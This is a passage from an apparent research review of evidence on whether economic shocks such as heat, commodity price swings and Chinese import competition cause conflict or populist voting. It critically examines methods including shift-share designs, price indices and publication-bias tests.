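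But heat also affects the body and mind. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite research showing that American baseball players retaliate more violently in hot weather, and that crime in the United States rises during heat waves. Hsiang and colleagues reviewed studies which found that drivers honk more in the heat and police officers in training are more willing to use force. Lost harvests don't explain this behaviour, and the economic explanation doesn't fully account for organised violence either. Bollfrass and Shaver (2015), in *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, found a link between heat and conflict within countries around the world, even in areas with hardly any farming.

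In the cleanest test, researchers varied the room temperature while people played games in laboratories in Nairobi and Berkeley. According to Burke and colleagues, heat made some players in Nairobi, who belonged to politically disadvantaged ethnic groups, more destructive in a game that allowed them to harm others. The heat didn't reduce anyone's income, so lost income cannot explain the result. Politics apparently explains at least part of it, although destroying another player's winnings is very different from joining a rebellion.

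These studies do not measure what share of heat's effect on conflict is economic. The share could be large in a farming region of the Sahel and almost zero in an American city. The meta-analyses therefore cannot isolate the effect of lost income on conflict. Using heat as an instrument for income would not solve this, because heat violates the exclusion restriction even more plainly than rain does.

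The estimates may also be small because the income losses were small. A year that is 0.3°C warmer than usual costs most people very little. A much larger loss of income could still produce a large rise in conflict, but the research on heat covers too few losses of that size to tell.

### Safety nets

If weather affects violence partly by reducing incomes, then replacing the lost income should weaken the effect. Burke and colleagues review three studies that tested this. Each measured how strongly the weather affected violence before and after a government programme expanded, in places that benefited and places that did not.

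In India, the programme was a government guarantee of work in rural areas. Thiemo Fetzer found that the link between monsoon rains and the Naxalite rebellion, a long-running Maoist insurgency, weakened after the guarantee began. This is the most relevant of the three studies because the outcome was organised political violence and the programme offered work.

In Indonesia, poor rainfall led to more suicides, but this effect fell by two thirds after the government expanded a cash transfer programme. In Mexico, the cash transfer programme Progresa weakened the link between heat and homicide, but the link returned to its original strength over the following five years, for reasons that are unclear. The initial drop suggests that money can reduce even violence that heat contributes to directly, though families may also have spent some of the money on keeping cool.

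Only the Indian study shows that a safety net can weaken the link between a shock and rebellion, since suicide and homicide are not forms of political instability. There is some historical support from China, where droughts between 1470 and 1900 led to fewer peasant revolts once farmers had adopted the sweet potato, which tolerates drought. A 2025 evidence review by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, also reports promising results from Ethiopia, India and Kenya, but describes this research as still emerging.

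Political inclusion, as well as money, may affect whether drought leads to violence. In the Sahel, drought drives herders onto farmland before the harvest, and fights break out. Burke and colleagues cite evidence that these fights are less common where herders are better represented in the national government. Herders there have another way to settle the dispute, though the drought is no milder.

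All three government programmes helped people through bad seasons, so, like the rainfall studies, they provide limited evidence about permanent losses. Someone whose occupation has disappeared would need support for much longer. The Mexican result is a reason to check whether the benefits last.

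## Commodity prices and armed conflict

The world prices of raw goods such as coffee and oil offer a cleaner test than the weather of whether lost income leads to conflict. When Vietnam exports much more coffee, the world price falls and Colombian growers lose income, without the heat or washed-out roads that bad weather can bring. The main problem is that a war in a large exporting country could itself move the world price, so researchers have to check for this.

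### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas studied 978 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a civil war that had begun in the 1960s. They tested whether violence changed more in municipalities that produced a lot of coffee or oil when the prices of those goods changed. Colombia was the world's second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, and its own exports could affect the price, so they used only the part of the coffee price that tracked exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia.

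Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and 14 percent more deaths in coffee-growing municipalities, compared with those that grew no coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee areas. Paramilitaries reportedly paid regular salaries above the legal minimum wage, so joining them was an alternative to farm work. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because an earlier draft of the study put the increases at only 4 to 8 percent.

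Data on coca growing, much of it from satellites, showed no extra planting in the coffee areas. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that farmers replaced their coffee with coca and the drug trade brought the violence.

Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose 14 percent more in oil-producing municipalities than elsewhere. Oil fields employ few people, but Colombian law gave each producing municipality a share of the royalties, and armed groups went after that money. In one municipality, paramilitaries forced officials to award public contracts to chosen firms and took 30 percent of the proceeds. Kidnappings of politicians and other leaders also increased with the oil price.

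Other goods showed the same split between wages and rents. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the pattern of coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil. The evidence for the four crops is weaker because the data on where farmers grew them come from 2005, after years of violence that could have changed what they planted.

Colombia was already at war throughout these years, so the study shows how prices affect the amount of fighting in a war, not whether they start one.

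### New wars and wars already under way

In a country-level study, *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. There was weak evidence that rising prices made existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. They took this as evidence against the idea that rebels are more tempted to seize a richer state. Higher revenue may instead help governments fight rebels, and higher incomes may give individuals less reason to keep fighting.

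Bazzi and Blattman found that export prices affected economic growth more strongly and more reliably than rainfall did, so a weak effect on national income does not explain the lack of new wars.

Their result contradicted a 2010 study by Brückner and Ciccone, which found that falling export prices led to civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa. Bazzi and Blattman could reproduce that finding only with data from 1983 onwards, an older coding of the war records, and standard errors without the usual correction for small samples. When they kept the rest of the 2010 method but used six other measures of war, the combined effect of the price shocks was not significant at the 10 percent level for any of them. In a 2011 working paper, Bazzi and Blattman argued that errors and publication bias had probably distorted the whole literature on income and political instability.

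*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 46 natural experiments, studies that use price changes from outside the conflict area. It found no effect on average, but opposite effects for different commodities. The table gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation. Blair and colleagues could convert 88 estimates from 37 of the studies to this scale.

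| Commodity | Estimates | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 (p = 0.001) | +0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | +0.004 (p = 0.027) | +0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | +0.003 (p = 0.402) |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 (p = 0.592) | +0.006 (p = 0.726) |
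| All, with equal weight for each type | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.619) | +0.004 (p = 0.223) |

The fixed-effects average describes the studies in the sample and gives precise ones much more weight. (It is unrelated to country fixed effects.) The random-effects average allows the true effect to differ from place to place, so it is a better guide to places that nobody has studied.

For oil, both methods give the same result. For agriculture, switching to random effects shrinks the estimate by more than half, and it is no longer statistically significant. Blair and colleagues conclude that higher crop prices reduce conflict, but this conclusion is secure only for the studies they collected. Their estimate of how much the true effect varies implies that higher crop prices would increase conflict in about four out of ten settings. The evidence that larger rents increase violence is therefore more consistent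 than the evidence that higher wages reduce it.

Even figures this small can amount to a lot of violence. In an earlier draft, Blair and colleagues applied the fixed-effects figure to coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia, where the price of coffee rose by 190 percent between 1993 and 1998, and found that it implied 55 percent fewer attacks. The random-effects figure would imply a fall of about 24 percent.

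Some of the variation among crops fits the distinction between wages and rents. In the Philippines, higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms with many workers did. Artisanal minerals, which people dig with simple tools, provide a lot of work but are easy to steal. On balance, higher prices for them led to slightly more conflict. But few of the studies measured how much labour a commodity needs, so Blair and colleagues inferred it from the type of commodity.

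*The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2017) found that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in food-producing areas but increased fighting over the harvest.

Blair and colleagues included unpublished papers and found no sign of publication bias, which counts against Bazzi and Blattman's suspicion, at least for this part of the literature. However, their averages combine the start, continued presence and intensity of conflicts. Bazzi and Blattman's null result was still the main evidence on whether crop prices affect the start of full civil wars.

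### Three ways to build a price index

The study of 118 poorer countries that Ciccone published in November 2025 returned to that question, using Bazzi and Blattman's own data. Most countries export several crops, so an analyst has to combine their prices into one index. He compared three methods:

1. A fixed-weight basket averages the prices of all the crops a country exports, and each crop keeps the same share throughout.
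2. A principal-export index follows the price of the country's main agricultural export and ignores the rest.
3. A time-varying basket updates the shares every year, using exports from two to four years earlier. Bazzi and Blattman used this method.

The first and third can differ widely. Suppose a country exports two goods whose log prices stay at 5 and 3. (Economists take logarithms so that equal percentage changes count equally.) If each good makes up half of exports, the index is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. If the first good's share then falls to 0.4, the fixed-weight index stays at 4, but the time-varying index falls to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, as if every price had fallen by 18 percent.

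The size of this false shock depends on the units. Bazzi and Blattman set every price to 1 in the year 2000, so a change in shares moves the index only if the two prices have diverged relative to that year. If one price were twice the other on this scale, the same shift in shares would move the index by 0.07 instead of 0.2. A change of 0.07 is still more than a third of a typical three-year price shock in the global data.

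The most serious problem is that export shares can shift because of politics. If farmers expect fighting and abandon their coffee, coffee's share of exports falls before the war begins. The index then changes because people expect war, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that price changes cause war. Using shares from earlier years does not solve this, since people can anticipate fighting years ahead. Ciccone (2018), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, adds that shares depend on the value of exports, so a price change two to four years ago can register as a new shock today.

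The data on shares are also poor. For many countries, Bazzi and Blattman had to collect figures at five-year intervals and fill in the years between. Where the earliest years were missing, they used the first shares available. In the 2020 version of his paper, Ciccone objected that some of the movement in the time-varying index therefore comes from guesswork.

There is a good argument for updating the shares, though. Over fifty years a country may stop exporting cocoa and start exporting oil, but an index with fixed shares would still give cocoa prices a large weight. Bazzi and Blattman argue that time-varying weights can measure the shock more precisely, and that the export mixes of the 1950s do not represent later decades. War can affect fixed weights too if they are averages over the whole period, because they then include postwar exports, which the war may have changed.

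The principal-export index is simple and does not rely on export shares that change over time, but it misses much of what a diversified country sells. This adds noise, which tends to push estimates towards zero.

Fixed weights are better for testing whether price changes cause wars, because then only prices can change the index from year to year. The choice matters much less for the meta-analysis, where Blair and colleagues got similar results after dropping the studies with time-varying weights.

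### How firm the new result is

With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in agricultural prices over three years lowered the risk of civil war onset by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the full sample, or about 30 percent of the base rate. The p-values for two versions of the fixed weights were 0.030 and 0.034. With time-varying weights, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

For each sample, the table shows the estimated effect of a one-unit rise in the log price index on the probability of war onset, with standard errors in brackets. The fixed weights are each country's average export shares over the period.

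| Sample | Time-varying basket | Principal export | Fixed-weight basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1957–2007 | −0.001 (0.008) | −0.010 (0.009) | −0.031 (0.015) |
| All countries, 1980–2007 | −0.017 (0.015) | −0.036 (0.022) | −0.061 (0.032) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1957–2007 | −0.015 (0.014) | −0.023 (0.015) | −0.047 (0.023) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1980–2007 | −0.042 (0.030) | −0.065 (0.033) | −0.098 (0.050) |

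All twelve estimates are negative, which is mildly reassuring, although they come from overlapping data. In Africa after 1980, the 95 percent confidence interval for the time-varying index runs from about −0.10 to +0.02. This just includes the fixed-weight estimate, so the two estimates do not clearly differ. In the full sample from 1957, they do differ, because the interval for the time-varying index excludes an effect as large as the fixed-weight estimate.

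The African results are fragile. Ciccone counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.10, but his fixed-weight estimates for Africa are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. For three-year shocks, the p-values are about 0.05 to 0.055. For annual shocks, the combined effect over three years has p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, and the one individual year that he counts as significant has p-values of 0.071 and 0.062. The African sample after 1980 has 1,007 country-years and a base rate of 2.6 percent, so these estimates depend on only about 26 new wars. Reclassifying a few of them, as researchers did in the dispute over rainfall, could easily change the results.

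The focus on agriculture also strengthens Ciccone's result. When he puts crops, minerals and oil into one fixed-weight index, the estimate for all countries since 1957 falls to −0.014 and is not significant at the 5 percent level. Separating crops from oil makes theoretical sense because they should have opposite effects, and he had already reported separate results in 2018. But his paper led with commodities in general until the 2025 version, which leads with crops.

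Some of his other results are hard to reconcile with opportunity cost. Price shocks had no significant effect when he counted all conflicts with at least 25 deaths, although small rebellions also need recruits. Ciccone suggests that many small conflicts are too local for national price data to capture. Within Africa, falling prices led to war in countries where commodity exports were small relative to the economy, but not where they were large. If lost income were the cause, one would expect the reverse. He also found the effect in countries with low inequality but not in those with high inequality, which does not fit well with explanations based on grievance.

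I would still give his estimate more weight than the null result, because his index measures prices and the other index partly measures something else.

Even so, a typical fall in crop prices would add only about one new civil war for every 180 country-years, and this estimate doesn't show whether crop prices improve forecasts. The effect also seems to depend on poverty. When Ciccone split the countries by income in 2018, falling commodity prices led to civil wars in the poorer half but not in the richer half. Even the richer half consists largely of middle-income countries, so his results give no reason to expect lost wages to start civil wars in high-income countries.

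## Chinese imports and elections in America and Europe

In rich democracies, researchers have looked for the political effects of economic shocks mainly in elections. They have most studied the surge in imports from China, whose share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, according to *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020). This shock is a closer parallel to displacement by AI than a drought is, because the lost American manufacturing jobs did not come back after a season, as a harvest does. But these studies measure votes, donations and seats, which are not political instability in themselves.

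### Estimating a county's exposure

Nobody records how much Chinese competition each county's workers face, so researchers estimate it with a shift-share design. The design combines the county's mix of industries (the shares) with the national growth of imports in each industry (the shifts, or shocks), both of which statistical offices record.

| Industry | Share of jobs, County A | Share of jobs, County B | Growth in China's share of the US market |
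|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 20% | 5% | 10 points |
| Machinery | 5% | 20% | 2 points |
| Everything else | 75% | 75% | none |

To get a county's exposure, multiply each industry's share of jobs by its import growth and add up the results:

County A: 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 points

County B: 0.05 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.9 points

Both counties have a quarter of their workers in manufacturing, and County A is more exposed only because it makes furniture. Autor and colleagues hold the manufacturing share constant, so they mostly compare places like these two rather than factory towns with cities full of offices. They use 397 manufacturing industries and measure exposure for commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share a labour market.

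Imports can also grow for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports rise, but so does hiring in County A, and the damage from Chinese competition looks smaller than it was. Autor and colleagues therefore predict each area's exposure from its industry mix ten years earlier and the growth of Chinese sales in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Suppose China gained 8 points in those countries' furniture markets and 3 in machinery. If the industry mix had not changed, the predicted exposure would be 1.75 points for County A and 1.0 for County B. Autor and colleagues use these predictions as an instrument, which means the analysis uses only the variation in actual exposure that the predictions account for.

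This method works if Chinese exports grew everywhere because Chinese factories became more productive. It would fail if, for example, furniture makers in all rich countries declined at the same time for some other reason.

### What changed in exposed American districts

The table shows how much more the outcome changed in a place at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if its t-value is about 2 or more, or about -2 or less.

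| Outcome | Extra change | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5 points | 2.0 |
| Donations from liberal donors, 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Donations from conservative donors, 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
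| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +12 points | 2.0 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–2010 | +15 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point | 1.9 |

Autor and colleagues call this "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological realignment. That fairly describes the overall pattern but is a little strong for most of the individual results, which are borderline significant. They interpret the donations as polarisation because contributions from liberal and conservative donors grew, while those from moderates did not grow significantly. But the estimates for moderate and conservative donors differ by less than the margin of error on either, so only the rise among liberal donors is clear.

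It is also odd that Republicans won more seats without winning more votes. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the winner, and lost them in safe ones. This is plausible, but none of the estimates behind it is statistically significant. The overall effect on the Republican vote share could be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5.

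Most of the surge in Chinese imports was over by 2008, yet up to that year exposure to it had no effect on which party won House seats. The effect appeared in 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, brought many new members into Congress. It lasted until at least 2016, but a study done in 2008 would have missed it. Most of the losses were among moderate Democrats.

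Studies with an earlier baseline found that exposed voters first moved toward the Democrats. Che, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, measured exposure by a change in the law. Until 2000, Congress reviewed tariffs on Chinese goods each year and could have let them rise from an average of about 4 percent to 34 percent. It then gave up that review, and the industries whose tariffs could have risen the most were the most exposed. Compared with the 1990s, the Democratic share of the House vote rose 2.2 percentage points more in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th. This advantage peaked in 2008 and was gone by 2016.

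Che and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the parties' positions on trade. In the early 2000s, House Democrats were significantly more likely than Republicans to vote to restrict trade. From 2012 to 2016, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to do so, or more likely, although these later estimates are imprecise. Voters in exposed places may therefore have wanted trade restrictions throughout and switched parties to get them. If so, part of the Republican gain that Autor and colleagues found after 2002 came from Democrats losing support they had gained earlier.

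The two studies disagree on other points. Che and colleagues found no significant effect on turnout or on presidential votes. Autor and colleagues reply that the presidential estimate covers an earlier period and combines elections with and without a sitting president running. That could explain the difference, but a one-point effect with a t-value of 1.9 is uncertain enough that a conflicting result is not surprising.

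### Nationalist parties and Brexit

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig applied the same design to 15 West European countries from 1988 to 2007 and found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and far-right parties. In a second study, they found that more exposed British regions voted more strongly to leave the European Union in 2016. A 2025 essay on the China shock by Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, still presents the European results as the same trend researchers found in the United States.

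The Brexit result is harder to interpret than the others. Only one such referendum took place in the period, so analysts cannot compare how a region voted before and after the imports arrived. The old industrial regions may already have been more hostile to the European Union by then.

The wider European result has a different weakness. Colantone and Stanig divided manufacturing into only 14 broad industries, compared with 397 for Autor and colleagues, so a few large shocks can account for the whole result.

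### Regions that share industries

Two counties that make furniture share other shocks besides Chinese competition, even if they are a thousand miles apart. A housing slump or a rise in timber prices hurts both. If they then vote alike, they should not be counted as two independent pieces of evidence, just as neighbouring African countries should not be when they share a drought. Conventional standard errors account at most for links between places that are geographically close, so they miss the link between distant counties with the same industry.

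In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) tested how often the usual statistical tests find an effect where none exists. They kept the real industry shares and the real changes in employment and wages for 722 American commuting zones, but replaced the import shocks with random numbers, repeating this 30,000 times. Because the random numbers could not have affected anyone's job, only about 5 percent of the samples should have shown a significant effect. The usual tests found one in up to 55 percent of samples, and in up to 45 percent when they allowed for correlation within each state.

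Adão and colleagues then devised standard errors that allow for shared industries. These widened the confidence intervals for the effect of Chinese imports on American labour markets by 23 to 66 percent, but the effects remained significant, so the finding that Chinese imports reduced American employment still holds.

Adão and colleagues did not test votes, and the political results are much closer to losing statistical significance. If the standard errors of Autor and colleagues grew by the same proportions, the t-value for electing a Republican to the House would fall from 2.0 to between 1.6 and 1.2, and the t-value for liberal donations would fall from 2.3 to between 1.9 and 1.4. With the smallest correction, turnout would be the only significant result left in the table above, and with the largest there would be none. This is only a rough guide, because the size of the correction depends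 on the outcome, and Autor and colleagues grouped their data differently from the studies that Adão and colleagues corrected. But it is a good reason not to rely on any single American estimate.

### Random shares or random shocks

Wider confidence intervals do not correct a biased comparison. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025) explain that an analyst can justify a shift-share design by arguing that either the shares or the shocks are as good as random.

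Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift developed the first approach. In the example, it requires that County A and County B would have changed their votes the same way if China had never exported anything. The number of industries does not matter, but each industry's share must be unrelated to other causes of political change. A few industries usually account for most of the estimate, so researchers can concentrate on defending the assumption for those industries.

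Park (2026) points out in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* that regions with different industries also differ in their population, economic interests and history. This makes it hard to believe that their votes would have changed in the same way without Chinese imports. If furniture counties were already becoming more Republican because of religion or race, a shift-share design would count that change as an effect of Chinese imports.

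The second approach allows for furniture counties being different, but requires that China's gains in each industry were unrelated to political trends in the places where that industry is located. If there were only two industries, the trend in furniture counties would still bias the result. But with hundreds of industries, some of the hardest hit will be in places that were drifting right and others in places that were drifting left, so these biases tend to cancel. This requires many separate shocks and no industry large enough to dominate the result.

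The American data suit this second approach better than the first. However, *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), which developed it, used it to re-examine the effect of Chinese imports on manufacturing jobs, not on voting. Political scientists have been slow to take up either approach. Park reviewed 35 articles with shift-share designs in political science journals and found that only about half of those published since 2021 cited one of the two.

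### The European result under corrected methods

Park also re-tested Colantone and Stanig's European result. His advisers posted the unfinished draft in 2026, after his death. He had to reconstruct the industry data from public sources and could cover only the elections from 2001 to 2007. The table shows the estimated effect of Chinese imports on the nationalism of the parties that a region's voters chose, with standard errors in brackets.

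| | Conventional errors | Errors corrected for shared industries | Corrected errors and extra controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the median party | 0.65 (0.26) | 0.65 (0.21) | 3.64 (10.98) |
| Average position, weighted by votes | 0.32 (0.12) | 0.32 (0.10) | −0.74 (2.54) |
| Strength of the instrument (F-statistic) | 174 | 67 | 0.13 |

With the correction alone, both estimates remain significant at the 1 percent level. The draft's text describes the corrected standard errors as larger, but they are smaller in its results table.

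The result disappears only with the extra controls. Park added them because Chinese import growth was persistently higher in some industries and countries than in others, and a shock that is predictably large is not random. The controls remove each industry's usual import growth in each country, and the average import growth for each year. This eliminates about three quarters of the variation in the shocks, and with only seven years of data, the remaining variation is too small to learn from.

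Park concluded that the original findings lack good causal support. That is right in the narrow sense that nobody has shown the European shocks to be as good as random. But the last column is not evidence against an effect, because the instrument predicts almost nothing (its F-statistic is 0.13). The confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about −18 to +25, which includes zero, the original estimate and effects many times larger. The re-test changes little about the European result, which is significant under the corrected errors but depends on an assumption that the data are too limited to check.

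### From counties to a country

The best-known claim about Chinese imports and politics is that they made Donald Trump president. It comes from a calculation by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) in *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*. They estimated that each extra point of import exposure between 2000 and 2014 raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 1.67 points between 2000 and 2016. They then estimated how each county would have voted if its exposure had grown less, and added up the county votes in each closely contested state.

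| State | Actual Republican lead in votes | If import growth had been 25% smaller | If import growth had been 50% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13,107 | −29,608 | −72,324 |
| Wisconsin | 24,081 | −8,455 | −40,991 |
| Pennsylvania | 73,224 | 21,739 | −29,746 |

If import growth had been a quarter smaller, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan and Wisconsin but still lost the election. If it had been half as large, she would also have won Pennsylvania and become president, with 278 electoral votes to 260.

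The calculation shows how close the election was more than how powerful the shock was. It also assumes the estimate of 1.67 is exact, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.0. In the last column, Pennsylvania changes hands only if the true effect is at least 1.2 points, and about a third of the interval lies below that.

Autor and colleagues call their exercise "extremely restrictive". It assumes that imports affected the result only by moving votes between the two parties, with the same candidates and the same Congress. Without the China shock, Republicans might have nominated someone else. Autor and colleagues still see little reason to think the exercise overstates the effect of the shock.

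Every study of this kind compares places with one another, which isn't enough to calculate a national total. Suppose Chinese imports moved County A by 3 points towards the Republicans and County B by 1 point. The gap between them is 2 points. It would also be 2 points if County A had moved 1 point towards the Republicans and County B 1 point towards the Democrats, or if they had moved 5 and 3 points towards the Republicans. If the counties have equal numbers of voters, their combined swing to the Republicans is 2 points in the first case, zero in the second and 4 points in the third. The comparison measures only the gap, so to get a national total the analyst has to assume that a county with no exposure to Chinese imports would not have moved at all.

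That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Voters in unexposed places may have gained from cheaper goods and rewarded the parties that favoured trade. They may also have seen closed factories on television and voted as if their own had closed, or responded to a party that had changed its programme to win the exposed districts.

Comparing whole countries avoids this problem because it includes the unexposed places. In 2021, Andreas Bergh and Anders Kärnä compared 33 European countries between 1980 and 2017 and found no positive association between globalisation and the populist vote. Gains elsewhere may have offset a real local effect. The comparison may also have missed a national effect, because countries differ in many ways and a broad index of globalisation includes far more than competition from low-wage factories. Even so, the result means that the local studies cannot be taken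 as proof of a national effect.

The gap between local and national effects could be even wider for AI. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had unusually large political effects because the losses fell on particular towns and on men without degrees, while earlier technological change affected wealthy cities and factory towns alike. If AI displaced office workers everywhere at once, more and less exposed places would differ little, and researchers comparing them could find almost no effect even during a large national swing.

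### Who moves, and in which direction

Exposure to Chinese imports raised the chance that American counties with a white majority would elect a conservative Republican. In counties where white residents were a minority, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, almost entirely in place of moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because far more districts have a white majority.

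The evidence for this split is uneven. The effect is more statistically significant in minority-white counties (t = 2.7) than in white-majority counties (t = 1.6 by 2016), but the minority-white counties correspond to only 62 of the 432 districts. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data into groups raises the risk of false positives, but they had a reason to look for this split because surveys already showed white and non-white Americans diverging.

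Autor and colleagues offer two explanations, which they cannot separate. When factories close, local tax revenue falls and demand for benefits rises, so groups may compete harder for public money and turn to politicians they expect to side with them. Alternatively, hardship may strengthen people's attachment to their ethnic group, which politicians can then exploit. Voters of both kinds do seem to have agreed about trade itself. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that import competition made representatives more likely to support protectionist bills, and that the effect was equal in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts.

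The political effect of a shock may also depend on how the losses are divided between groups, which a forecast based only on the number of jobs lost would miss. Jones, Owen and Sung (2024) measured the gap in import exposure between white and Black workers in American commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. Where the shock fell more heavily on white workers, expressions of hostility towards Black people and the Republican presidential vote both increased, even with the total size of the shock held constant.

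Luigi Guiso and colleagues found in 2019 that globalisation and the financial and debt crises increased support for populist parties more in eurozone countries than in the rest of Europe. A government that shares a currency cannot devalue it and has less freedom to respond to a shock, so voters may conclude that no established party can help them. This explanation fits the evidence, but countries did not join the euro at random, and some members already had weak economies and unpopular governments before the shocks.

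## Publication bias in research on economic insecurity and populism

In *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization*, Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 causal studies of populism and economic insecurity, meaning the risk that workers and households will suffer economic losses. The studies cover imports, layoffs, automation, austerity, debt and bank failures, mostly in Western Europe and North America. All 36 report that insecurity increases support for populists.

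The 36 studies contain 144 estimates, of which 96 are significantly positive, 41 are insignificant and 7 are significantly negative. If insecurity had no effect, chance alone would produce about 4 significantly positive results in 144 tests. To get 96 by chance, researchers would have had to run about 3,800 tests and leave nearly all the rest unreported. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but a flaw shared by many of the studies could be.

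### Why unanimity is a warning

Even when an effect is real, some studies should fail to detect it. If each study had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, all 36 would detect it about once in 3,000 times. If each had a 95 percent chance, all 36 would detect it 16 percent of the time.

This calculation is a little unfair, because a study needed only one significantly positive estimate to count as a success, and the average study reported four estimates. If every study had four independent estimates, each with a two-thirds chance of being significantly positive, there would be about a 64 percent chance that all 36 studies would succeed. But estimates in the same paper usually share most of their data, so they are far from independent.

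Another sign of publication bias is that all 48 insignificant and negative estimates come from papers that also have a significantly positive result. The literature has no paper that found no effect at all. Some of the 48 estimates even make the paper more interesting. In Brazil, for example, job insecurity among men increased support for the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro, while insecurity among women reduced it.

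Scheiring and colleagues searched unpublished work, including doctoral theses, for papers with null results and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers often abandon such projects before writing them up. Scheiring and colleagues may also have excluded some of these papers themselves, because they included a study only if it "identifies a causal association". Taken literally, this rule excludes any study that looked for an association and found none.

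### Testing for missing results

One sign of publication bias is a jump in the number of results just above a t-value of 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. A t-value of 1.9 is almost as strong evidence as one of 2.0, so without bias the two should be about equally common.

Scheiring and colleagues tested for a jump at 1.96 in two ways, with conflicting results. First they fitted a smooth curve to the t-values on each side and found no significant gap between the curves (p = 0.607). Then they tested whether bands around 1.96 contained equal numbers of estimates above and below it, and found a significant imbalance in every band they tried.

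Neither test is decisive. With only 144 estimates, the first could easily miss a real jump. The second assumes that, without bias, t-values would be equally common on both sides of 1.96, but there may be more above it if most of the studies measure a real effect.

A different approach compares precise studies with imprecise ones. The studies measure insecurity and populism in too many ways to average their effects directly, so Scheiring and colleagues converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together when other variables are held constant. With t as the t-value and n as the number of observations, the formulas are

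r = t / √(t² + n − 1)

standard error of r = r / t

A t-value of 2 gives a partial correlation of 0.10 with 400 observations but only 0.02 with 10,000.

A funnel plot shows each estimate against its precision. Without publication bias, imprecise estimates scatter widely but evenly around the precise ones, forming an upside-down funnel. In the populism literature, the precise estimates lie close to zero and the imprecise ones cluster on the positive side, leaving the other half of the funnel mostly empty.

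To measure this asymmetry, Scheiring and colleagues fitted the line

r = α₀ + α₁ × (standard error of r) + random error

If α₁ is positive, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests publication bias. The intercept, α₀, is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, whose estimate publication bias should not inflate.

An invented example shows how well this works. Suppose the true partial correlation is 0.02 everywhere, but researchers publish only positive, statistically significant results. The table shows the average partial correlation they would publish.

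| Observations | Standard error | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 1,100 | 0.03 | 0.073 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.120 |

With equal numbers of published studies of each size, the simple average is 0.073, more than three times the true value. A line fitted against the standard error, with more weight on precise studies, has an intercept of 0.005, which is too low. Using the square of the standard error instead gives an intercept of 0.024, which is close to the true value. The correction is worth making, but its result depends on the form of the equation.

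Scheiring and colleagues tried both forms and a third version that uses sample size as an instrument for the standard error. All three showed publication bias, and the effect remained positive after each correction. The average partial correlation fell from 0.058 to 0.016.

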